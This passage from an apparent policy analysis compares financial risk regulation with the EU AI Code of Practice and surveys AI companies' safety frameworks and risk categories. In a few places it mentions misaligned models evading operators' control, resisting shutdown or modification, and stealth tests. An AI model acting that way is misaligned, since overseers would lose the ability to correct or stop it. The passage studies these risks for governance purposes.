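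In 2019 the SEC deleted its examples of risk factors from Regulation S-K. *FAST Act Modernization and Simplification of Regulation S-K* (2019) explains that the examples "could anchor or skew the registrant's risk analysis" (the registrant is the company filing the report). The fault-tree experiments give some support to this concern, because people who saw an incomplete list of causes underestimated how likely the missing ones were. The SEC was also concerned that companies would feel obliged to discuss every example, even those that mattered little to their business.

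The supporters cited in the SEC's release were companies, trade associations, and law and accounting firms. The only opponent was the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors. It considered the examples useful and doubted that deleting them would make companies' disclosures more specific.

In 2020 the SEC went further and required companies to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, sort them under headings, and add a summary of up to two pages if the section is longer than 15 pages, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Risk Factor Disclosure Requirements*. The SEC wanted shorter, less generic sections, but they got longer. The average section in large companies' reports was 12 pages before these changes, according to *Form 10-K Risk Factor Disclosure Benchmarking* (Morrison, 2023). *Limited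 Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026) found an average of 14.3 pages and 32 risk factors among 427 S&P 500 companies in the fifth year under the new rules. Nearly a third of the companies had a heading for "general risk factors", against the SEC's advice.

These figures are weak evidence of the effect of deleting the examples. Three of the five examples described young or struggling companies, so they can hardly have influenced the largest firms in the country. A pandemic, wars and new tariffs in these years would also have lengthened any accurate list of risks.

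The figures are better evidence about the effects of precise and vague wording. *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) reports that 32 companies cut their risk factor sections from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer in the first year. The SEC had expected 40% of all companies to exceed the 15-page threshold, but only 19% of the 439 large companies in the study did. Some companies responded to a numerical threshold, as German firms did to the GDPR's countable duty. The duty to use headings was looser, and Kingsley and Jaconi found that the average company had five headings in every year of their study. In the fifth year, 75 companies put between 20 and 54 risk factors under a single heading.

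Companies must also update their risk factors each quarter if something material changes. Kingsley and Jaconi checked the first quarterly reports that 427 companies filed after 2 April 2025, when US trade policy was changing rapidly. Only 94 companies had updated their risk factors, and 81 of those mentioned trade policy. Some of the others may have already covered tariffs well enough in their annual reports.

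### Why generic warnings survive

Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, suggest why generic risk disclosures have survived decades of official disapproval. US law protects companies from some shareholder lawsuits over failed forecasts if the forecasts came with "meaningful" warnings. Cazier and colleagues read more than 500 court decisions from 1996 to 2015 and recorded whether the judge found the warnings adequate.

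Judges were less likely to reject warnings that were long and unspecific. Their most common reason for rejecting a warning was that the company had left out a material risk, and a general warning leaves out less than a specific one. SEC staff were less likely to write to a company about its risk factors if the wording resembled its competitors'. These findings are correlations, and the court cases include only companies that were sued. But they suggest that companies took a legal risk by following the official advice to be brief and specific.

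Companies can also easily see one another's wording. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that his firm keeps a database of companies' risk factors and the SEC's comments on them, which it uses to help clients write their own. *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a blog post by the law firm Allen Matkins, describes a study of what 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 between 2020 and 2023. No official list had named the pandemic as a risk, so companies could have written their own descriptions, but the four law professors who ran the study found "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures. If a regulator deletes its examples, firms can therefore still take examples from each other.

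A US company that names one more risk gains some protection from lawsuits and only has to write another paragraph. But a signatory of the Code that adds a risk to its list has to analyse it and may then have to assess it in full. If the Commission deleted the examples in Appendix 1.1, signatories would therefore probably copy one another's shortest lists rather than their longest.

In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested reducing the incentive for companies to list so many risks. Companies "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency" to guard against lawsuits, he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). He suggested a shared list of risks common to most companies, such as natural disasters, which a company could refer to instead of describing them again. Unlike the examples the SEC had deleted seven years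 earlier, this list would cover risks that companies no longer had to write about. He also suggested protecting companies from liability for not mentioning widely publicised events that affect most businesses, as Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform* explains.

### Formulas for some bank risks and judgement for the rest

Bank regulation also has a two-level list. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on international standards that the EU and other jurisdictions turn into law. Since 2004 the standards have had three "pillars". The first two govern how banks measure risk and how much capital they need, and the third requires public disclosure.

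Pillar 1 sets formulas for named risks: credit risk (borrowers do not repay), market risk (the bank's investments lose value) and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud or computer failure). The formulas use the bank's business to calculate its risk-weighted assets. The bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, must be at least 8% of that figure. For example, if a type of mortgage has a weight of 35%, 100 million euros of such mortgages count as 35 million, and the bank needs 2.8 million euros of capital. The same amount of company loans with a weight of 100% would need 8 million. Large banks may use their own models to estimate some inputs if their supervisor approves.

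Pillar 2 requires the bank to assess all its material risks, including those that no formula covers. For example, two banks may hold the same amount of identical mortgages, but one lends only in a town where most people work at the same factory. The formula can give both banks the same result, although the factory's closure would ruin only one of them. Under Pillar 2, the bank in the factory town should notice this risk and hold more capital. The supervisor reviews the bank's assessment and can demand more capital or better risk management.

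Pillar 1 resembles the Code's specified risks, and Pillar 2 its conditional ones, in whether a firm must examine a risk, but not in the method it must use. The Code prescribes no formula for the risk of biological weapons and no level at which that risk becomes unacceptable, since providers define their own tiers. In bank supervisors' terms, all the Code's risks are Pillar 2 risks, and the specified ones differ only in that a provider cannot declare them immaterial.

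Judgement can catch risks that formulas miss. The first Basel standard, of 1988, required the same capital for a loan to a sound company as for a loan to a shaky one. A bank could therefore charge the shaky company more interest without holding more capital, which encouraged banks to take more risk while still complying with the rule. The 2004 standard made the risk weights finer and added supervisory review, known as Pillar 2, to address risks the weights missed.

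Leaving risks to judgement has also failed. In 2007 the Basel formulas did not cover the risk that a bank cannot replace its short-term borrowing, and that risk brought down the British mortgage lender Northern Rock. The Basel Committee later adopted a fixed requirement that banks hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Supervisors moved this risk from judgement to a formula only after a crisis, and they could do so only because it can be expressed in money and days.

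### Climate risk and the first daily penalties

The Basel framework has no separate formula for climate change. Climate change can harm a bank in many ways, for instance if floods damage the houses that secure its mortgages or a carbon tax bankrupts a power company that owes it money. Since these losses would appear as ordinary credit losses, a bank could easily argue that its existing models already cover them.

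The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published a guide in 2020 that set out its non-binding expectations on climate-related and environmental risks. A 2022 ECB climate stress test found failings, according to the law firm Peters & Peters. ESG Today's *ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations* describes how the ECB sent each bank a letter in November 2022 with deadlines for managing these risks, then issued binding decisions backed by daily penalties to banks that missed their deadlines.

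The ECB (2025) announced a penalty for the Spanish bank ABANCA on 10 November 2025. Jones Day's *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement* calls it the first climate-related penalty the ECB has disclosed. The law firm A&L Goodbody dates the announcement about the French bank Crédit Agricole to 13 February 2026. The deadlines and delays in both cases come from the ECB's accounts, as reported by ESG Today and by ESG Post in *ECB fines ABANCA for failure to assess climate and environmental risks* and *ECB imposes €7.55m penalty on Crédit Agricole S.A. over climate risk breach*.

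| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| Deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Delay | 65 days | 75 days |
| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Average per day of delay | about €2,900 | about €100,700 |

The daily rates differ so much mainly because the ECB considers a bank's turnover as well as the seriousness and length of the breach, but both sums are small for a bank of that size.

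Both banks had failed to complete a "materiality assessment", in which a bank works out which climate and environmental risks matter to it. This corresponds to the step in the Code where a provider decides whether discrimination is a systemic risk. The ECB only had to show that the banks had not produced adequate assessments by the deadline, not that climate change threatened them, so the vagueness of "climate risk" gave them little protection.

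The ECB took five years to move from non-binding guidance to a penalty. At each step it asked a narrower question, starting with how banks in general should manage climate risk and ending with whether one bank had completed one document by one date. Most banks seem to have improved without being penalized. In 2025 the ECB reported significant progress and a large increase in advanced practices, but many banks still had to apply them more fully, according to ESG Today's *ECB Fines Spanish Bank ABANCA for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*. The threat of penalties is probably not the only reason banks improved, since investors and other EU climate laws were also pressing them to do so.

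The AI Office could copy the early steps by publishing what it expects an assessment of discrimination to contain, comparing providers' assessments, and writing to providers whose assessments fall short. The last step would be harder, because Article 101 provides for fines but not for penalties that accrue daily.

### Northern Rock and supervision by principle

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks and insurers until 2013, based its approach on eleven broad principles. Principle 6, for example, requires a firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". The principles were also a response to industry complaints about the cost of complying with a very long and detailed rulebook.

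Northern Rock funded long-term mortgages largely with short-term borrowing on the money markets. The markets froze in August 2007, and in September the bank needed emergency loans from the Bank of England. About eighteen months earlier, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock deserved the lightest form of supervision and had extended the time between its major risk reviews from two years to three.

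The FSA's internal auditors then examined how the agency had supervised the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. They found that supervisors had not followed up rigorously with the bank's managers on the weakness in its business model as markets changed. Too few people had supervised the bank directly, and their superiors had not checked the work properly (*FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock*, 2008). Nobody had kept records of some key meetings (*FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*).

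None of these failings concerns the wording of a principle. The supervisors had the power to question the bank about its funding but did not press it. According to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the FSA's board drew this conclusion and confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation". However, a regulator reviewing its own failure has some reason to blame how its approach was carried out rather than the approach itself. Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, reports that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the supervision had been unacceptable but thought it "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

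The design was probably part of the problem too. Even a distracted supervisor could have seen that a firm's liquid assets were below a fixed requirement. A broad principle requires supervisors to question the firm repeatedly, which is why Julia Black considers close contact a condition for such regulation. The FSA used the type of norm that needs the most supervision but provided the lightest supervision it offered. The AI Office could make the same mistake with conditional risks, because supervising them takes more staff time per model than checking whether a provider ran a standard test for cyber offence.

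### Payment protection insurance

The FSA's principles had more effect after the harm had occurred. Payment protection insurance covers a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, the borrower is too ill to work. British banks sold it widely, often to people who could not benefit from it. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers, upheld 89% of the complaints it received about this insurance in the year to March 2009.

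The FSA's detailed rules for insurance sales required a seller to provide a written summary that included any significant or unusual exclusions and, in a spoken sale, to tell the customer that reading it was important. The rules did not prescribe how the rest of the conversation should go, so a bank could hand over a correct summary while its salesperson mentioned only the advantages. Many customers paid the whole premium at the start and did not get back a proportionate share if they repaid the loan early. A customer who paid £2,000 for five years of cover and repaid the loan after one year might expect £1,600 back and receive far less.

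In August 2010 the FSA published a list, based partly on the principles, of common failings in these sales, and told firms to consider it when they handled complaints about past sales. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court. It argued that because the law did not let customers sue for a breach of the principles, the principles could not be a basis for compensation either. Although the industry had once complained about detailed rules, the association also argued that where the FSA had written such rules for a type of sale, a firm that followed them had done everything the principles required.

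The judge, Ouseley (2011), in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*, rejected both arguments. The ban prevented lawsuits over the principles, but the Ombudsman decides cases by what is "fair and reasonable" and would breach its own duty if it ignored them. The principles were also the "ever present substrata" beneath the detailed rules, and a firm always had to comply with both. The detailed rules alone would leave gaps. The FSA pointed out that none of them prohibited selling a policy to someone who could never claim on it, or one that cost more than it could ever pay out.

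The ruling has limits. The FSA itself accepted that a principle could not contradict a specific rule. The Ombudsman must give adequate reasons if it orders a firm to pay on principles alone. It is also unclear whether the Ombudsman had ever done so when a firm had followed every detailed rule. The Ombudsman's lawyer knew of no such case among tens of thousands of decisions, but the judge found the reasoning in the decisions he saw too thin to be sure.

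The banks did not appeal, according to New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011). Customers had by then made more than 1.5 million complaints, by the FSA's count. Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the estimated cost of the FSA's measures to the industry at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion, but the eventual cost was many times higher. A bank that had wrongly concluded in 2005 that the principles added nothing to the detailed rules therefore faced large costs.

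An AI provider that assessed only the four specified risks would in effect be arguing that the list exhausts its general duty under Article 55, much as the bankers argued that the detailed rules exhausted the principles. The English judgment does not bind EU courts, but its reasoning carries over fairly well, since a general duty has little point if a list of specific cases exhausts it. The FSA did have one advantage over the Commission, because its handbook expressly warned firms not to treat the detailed rules as exhausting the principles. The drafts of the Code contained a similar warning, but the drafters left it out of the final text.

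The Ombudsman was compensating customers, so it could ask what was fair without proving that a bank had been at fault, but the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. The British case is therefore stronger evidence that Article 55 extends beyond the Code's four risks than that the Commission could easily punish a provider that thought otherwise.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

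Financial supervisors have had decades to learn what a poor risk assessment looks like. The SEC's staff can compare a company's risk factors with those of the whole industry going back to 2005. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it has seen few assessments of any conditional risk. Experience does not help supervisors who are not paying attention, as Northern Rock showed, but an attentive supervisor who lacks it may still not recognise a gap in an assessment.

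Banks also report their loans, losses and funding to supervisors at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and supervisors routinely meet bank managers. The AI Office receives a signatory's safety framework and its reports on models, but it has to ask for anything else. It can then go deeper than most bank supervisors, because it can demand a model's weights and test the model itself. This power is better suited to investigations than to the routine monitoring that would show the Office where to investigate.

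Measurement is the hardest difference to overcome. Banks and supervisors can express most financial risks as an amount of money, and they have long records of loans that borrowers failed to repay. Even in the insurance scandal, a customer's loss was roughly the premiums paid plus interest. In the recruitment example, tests with paired CVs can measure a gap in scores, but no text specifies how large a gap is acceptable. For loss of control, there are hardly any past losses from which to calculate a probability. A Pillar 1 formula would therefore be hardest to write for loss of control, which the Code always requires providers to assess, and probably easiest for discrimination, which the Code does not always require them to assess.

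Climate risk is the closest of the four cases to an AI provider's situation, because banks also lacked an agreed measure and had little historical data. The ECB required them to document an assessment before anyone had a formula. But the ECB had an advantage, because a bank that ignores climate risk may lose its own money. The provider in the recruitment example does not bear the applicants' losses, just as the banks that sold worthless insurance did not bear their customers' losses. Those banks changed course after many customers complained and an ombudsman could order compensation. The AI Act gives a rejected applicant no right to compensation from the model's provider, and most applicants would never learn that a model had ranked them.

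## Which risk categories AI providers have adopted

AI companies began publishing lists of severe risks before any law required them to. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar documents, and four more joined later. The Code came out on 10 July 2025. If being on its list of specified risks affects what companies assess, the frameworks they have published since then should show some effect.

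### What twelve companies covered at the end of 2025

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. The counts below are the number of these companies that covered each risk.

| Risk | Companies covering it | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or some of these | 11 | Specified |
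| Cyberattacks | 11 | Specified |
| Loss of control, including AI that automates AI research | 8 | Specified |
| Manipulation | 2 (Google and Nvidia) | Specified |
| Discrimination | 2 (Cohere and Nvidia) | Conditional |

The count includes providers that covered only part of a category. For instance, Meta covered chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, and Cohere mentioned only malware under cyberattacks.

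Companies seldom explain their choice of risk categories. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. Most monitored two to four types of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left others out. All twelve scored 10% or less for having a process to discover new types of risk, a weak starting point for meeting the Code's duty to look for further risks.

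According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's May 2025 policy recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left out manipulation because the company, after consulting experts, concluded that this capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Cohere similarly rejected nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk that models could act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considered the studies of these risks immature.

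### Before and after the Code

The next table shows the main changes. Apart from Meta, all the companies in it have signed the Code's safety chapter.

| Company | Before the Code | After the Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | May 2026, compliance document: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic | May 2025: CBRN weapons and automated AI research, with cyber operations under evaluation | December 2025, compliance document as announced: cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026: also harmful manipulation |
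| Google | February 2025: no category for harmful manipulation | September 2025: harmful manipulation added. April 2026: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| xAI | Draft framework only | August 2025: malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons, and loss of control |
| Microsoft | – | December 2025 comparison: CBRN weapons, cyber operations, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | – | December 2025 comparison: CBRN weapons, cyber operations, automated AI research |
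| Mistral | No public framework | No public framework found |
| Meta (not a signatory) | – | July 2025: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks |

**OpenAI** now has two frameworks. The April 2025 version of the older one, the Preparedness Framework, had no category for persuasion or manipulation. OpenAI (2026) published the second on 28 May 2026 to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the Code. The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach.

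OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second document, covers exactly the four specified risks. Its entries for cyber offence and CBRN follow the Code almost word for word. For example, both texts refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

OpenAI changed the other two entries more. Its entry on loss of control starts with the Code's definition and adds, from California's law, autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Its entry on harmful manipulation starts with the "strategic distortion of human behavior", as the Code's does, but then adds influence operations and election interference. OpenAI left out the Code's reference to protected characteristics, which is the closest the four specified risks come to covering discrimination.

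OpenAI also defines no risk tiers for harmful manipulation, though it defines three each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release. The Code requires such tiers, so either OpenAI does not meet this requirement or the fuller version that the AI Office receives contains tiers that the public summary lacks.

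**Anthropic** also has two frameworks, and they differ more than OpenAI's. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, which Anthropic announced on 19 December 2025, lists cyber offence, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description of the same framework, in a sentence otherwise almost identical to December's.

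The December framework may already have covered manipulation, since an announcement is only a summary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) does not mention manipulation among the plan's risks either, but it also gives only examples. Because the sentences are nearly identical, manipulation was more likely added deliberately than left out by mistake in December.

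Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no thresholds for manipulation, cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses "separate documents" to address legal requirements that go further than the policy or differ from it.

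**Google** has kept a single framework. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a harmful manipulation category on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the Code. They attributed the category to Google's own research on how generative AI manipulates people and did not mention the Code. But they also described scenarios in which a misaligned model interferes with its operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" it, the same three verbs the Code uses for loss of control.

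Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is closer still to the language of the EU texts. It concerns severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", the term in the AI Act's definition. Its step for identifying risks considers models' capabilities, propensities and affordances, the same three groups of risk sources as in the Code's Appendix 1.3. However, Google did not adopt "loss of control" as a category and instead combined misalignment with AI research. Like OpenAI, Google calls its work on manipulation exploratory, although it defines one capability level for manipulation.

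The other signatories' public lists reflect the Code less. In December 2025, five months after the Code was published, the frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI still had no category for harmful manipulation. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework, but Stelling and colleagues found none. As a signatory, Mistral should have sent one to the AI Office if it has a model in the systemic-risk class. Meta's framework, dated four days after the Code, covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

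### Where discrimination appears

None of these documents lists discrimination, or any other conditional risk, as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, comes closest. Its framework covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, as well as child sexual exploitation. Cohere was on the Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, but it does not call these risks systemic. It builds models mainly for businesses and may have none in the class to which the Code's safety chapter applies. Still, it covers a risk that the Code leaves conditional and rejects parts of two that the Code specifies. This may be because a company that sells software to employers and banks has more to fear from a biased model than from one that helps someone build a bomb.

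Nvidia, which was not on the Commission's first list, includes "unlawful discrimination at-scale" among its potential risks from frontier models. The phrase would fit the recruitment example well. Its inclusion shows that a company can write discrimination into a framework designed for severe risks, so companies that leave it out do so by choice rather than technical necessity.

Anthropic studies discrimination but does not put it on either of its lists. In its July 2026 description, Anthropic mentions research on "societal impacts like representation and discrimination", child safety and election integrity. The recruitment firms in the example might well benefit from this research. But the research follows none of the Code's steps, so Anthropic need not set an acceptable level of bias or hold back a model that exceeds it. Anthropic does not explain in the description whether it considered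 discrimination under the Code and rejected it.

OpenAI's compliance document does not explain this either. The company describes a "holistic" process that draws on its own research, outside experts and governments, and then names the four categories it "currently" addresses. The public document does not show whether OpenAI first listed and analysed discrimination, as the Code requires.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

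OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance documents must satisfy a second list, from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations (METR, 2026), ten times the AI Act's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars have stricter duties and must publish a framework and comply with it.

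SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
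- a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control

These cover roughly the same ground as three of the Code's four specified risks. Harmful manipulation is the one missing.

OpenAI's compliance document uses "systemic" risks to mean both catastrophic risks under SB 53 and systemic risks under the AI Act. Its definition of systemic risk refers to "severe harm", including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. The definition omits the interests that Article 3(65) of the AI Act protects, such as public health and fundamental rights.

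The recruitment example shows how much the two definitions differ. Suppose the biased model wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants and each loses 5,000 euros in wages. Nobody dies, and the total loss of 50 million euros results from decisions at several hundred firms. This harm is far below California's threshold, and even if it were twenty times as large, it would fail the test because it does not come from a single incident. Article 3(65) sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses and does not require a single incident, and this harm easily meets its condition about spreading at scale.

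A risk may also fall under California's law but not the EU's. If a model helped someone cause an explosion that killed 60 people in Texas, the risk could count as catastrophic under California's law but might have no significant impact on the EU market.

OpenAI's document includes the EU definition by reference, and the word "including" means that the figures do not set a lower limit. Still, an employee deciding whether a risk belongs in the framework will find "50 fatalities" easier to apply than an article the document only cites. The figures are also much lower than those in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's precise figures therefore widened what counts as severe in a company document, at least for accidents and attacks, whereas the AI Act's vaguer reference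 to fundamental rights had no visible effect on it.

A company might also avoid fines by keeping its most ambitious promises out of its compliance framework, which would give it a reason to keep the list of risks in that framework short. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at GovAI, argues that separate documents were unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one framework.

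### Did the Code cause the match?

OpenAI's compliance document now has the same four categories as Appendix 1.4. Anthropic's does too, though it mentions sabotage separately. Four explanations other than the Code's influence could account for this.

The drafters may have taken their categories from the industry. If so, companies should have covered the four risks before July 2025, and for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks they largely had. In August 2024, METR found thresholds for such risks in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When Anthropic announced its intention to sign the Code, it wrote that the Code's frameworks "build upon" its own policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU's rules. The open letter from civil society groups complained about this in 2025. The Code therefore had little to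 do with companies adopting the first two categories, and perhaps a little more to do with loss of control, since several companies had a narrower category for automated AI research.

The same is true of California's list. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the stricter state bills failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law.

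Industry practice does not explain why the Code includes harmful manipulation. Anthropic had considered the risk and left it out, OpenAI had no category for it, and Google added it only after the Code. METR reported that only some companies evaluated advanced persuasion.

Another possible cause is that models have become more capable. A company that had seen its models become dangerously persuasive would presumably add manipulation to its own policy, whatever the law required. Google's addition fits this explanation, since the company has one framework and cited its own research. But the timing is equally consistent with a response to the Code, so Google's case doesn't show which explanation is right.

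Anthropic's case is more informative because the company has two lists. In July 2026, its compliance framework covered manipulation, but its voluntary policy for the same models did not. Manipulation was also missing from the four categories Anthropic (2026) had chosen a month earlier for its proposed obligations on frontier developers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, these were biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.

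Anthropic's lists of risk categories do not closely match its models' capabilities. The proposal cited the company's Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, but the voluntary policy of July 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks.

Companies may also have copied one another, as American companies did with early warnings about Covid-19. Google's framework cites Anthropic's compliance framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI published a separate compliance document five months after Anthropic did, which is some evidence of copying. But copying between companies does not explain OpenAI's wording on harmful manipulation, because OpenAI uses the Code's "strategic distortion", while Google's definition is based on a model's ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior".

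OpenAI could have taken that phrase from another document based on the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that draws mainly on the Code and that anyone may copy. It includes all four specified risks in nearly the Code's words. If OpenAI or its lawyers started from this template, the Code still influenced the result, but less directly.

The template also names the interests in the AI Act's definition, including fundamental rights. Its August 2025 version gave examples of other risks, such as concentration of power and threats to freedom of expression, but the November version omits them from the same passage. A company that copied the November version would therefore find four risks described in full and only a general instruction to look for more.

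Finally, **public documents may omit internal work**. Companies may have assessed manipulation for years before mentioning it, and may now assess discrimination without mentioning it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices and brief documents would score badly in their study. OpenAI calls its compliance document a "publicly available summary" of the framework it keeps for the Code, so the AI Office may have seen more than the public has.

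This possibility weakens any conclusion about what companies do, but it does not explain their lists well. If OpenAI had found discrimination to be a systemic risk, a summary that named the four other categories but not discrimination would be misleading. It is much more likely that OpenAI either rejected the risk or did not analyse it. Mistral has published nothing, so there is no basis for a similar inference about it.

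### Manipulation compared with discrimination

Comparing manipulation with discrimination isolates the effect of placement better than tracing the history of any one company. In December 2025, each risk appeared in two of the twelve frameworks. Both are hard to measure and absent from SB 53's definition, but only manipulation is a specified risk.

By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had added manipulation to their compliance documents, bringing the number of companies covering it to at least four. Neither they nor Google had added discrimination.

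| | Manipulation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| In the Code | Specified | Conditional |
| In SB 53's definition | Absent | Absent |
| Companies covering it in December 2025 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Added to OpenAI's or Anthropic's compliance documents by July 2026 | Both | Neither |
| In Anthropic's voluntary policy, July 2026 | Absent | Absent |

Precise wording cannot explain this difference, because "harmful manipulation" is at least as vague as "discrimination", which has an established meaning in EU law. The timing also suggests that the Code was the cause. The two companies added manipulation in the months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, rather than soon after they signed.

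There are two reasons for caution. The drafters chose manipulation because they thought it was specific to the most advanced models, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have reached the same view independently. However, OpenAI still calls harmful manipulation a "nascent" area, and Anthropic left it out of its own policy, so neither seems to have been convinced by the evidence alone. The comparison also rests on two companies, both American and both subject to California's law. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had the same reasons to add manipulation, so newer versions of their frameworks would be a useful check.

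The Code is therefore probably why these two companies list harmful manipulation. It may have changed little beyond the lists, since OpenAI's document still has no tiers for the risk. If the AI Office moved discrimination to Appendix 1.4 when it next reviews the Code, that would be a cleaner test of the Code's influence. If the Code does determine what signatories list, they would probably add discrimination to their compliance documents within about a year, while Meta's policies and the signatories' voluntary ones would probably change much less.

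## How far AI providers test the vaguely worded risks

The four specified risks have the same status in the Code. If companies still test one of them much less than the others, its wording might be the reason, since placement cannot explain the difference.

### The four specified risks at OpenAI and Google

In its compliance framework of May 2026, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It does not yet do this for harmful manipulation because it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". Manipulation is also the only specified risk for which OpenAI publishes no tiers, although the passage on it mentions "this risk tier", so the unpublished version may define one.

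OpenAI's work on the other three risks is also uneven. It calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. The dangerous levels in its CBRN tiers cover only biological and chemical risks. OpenAI is still working out how a model could contribute to nuclear or radiological attacks, and it considers nuclear weapons development impossible to study fully without classified information.

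Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested the same risks before releasing the model in November 2025.

| Specified risk | OpenAI's framework, May 2026 | Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Severity and probability estimated, three tiers | Solved 11 of 12 hacking challenges in one set and none of 13 in another |
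| CBRN weapons | Severity and probability estimated, three tiers | Exam-style questions, expert attempts to extract dangerous help, outside testers |
| Loss of control | Severity and probability estimated, three tiers, mostly exploratory | Solved 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 on stealth |
| Harmful manipulation | No estimate yet, no published tiers | Experiments with human participants |

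Cyber offence is the easiest to test, because a model either breaks into the target or fails. Google also has a method for relating test scores to real harm. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers and how much of that work AI could take over.

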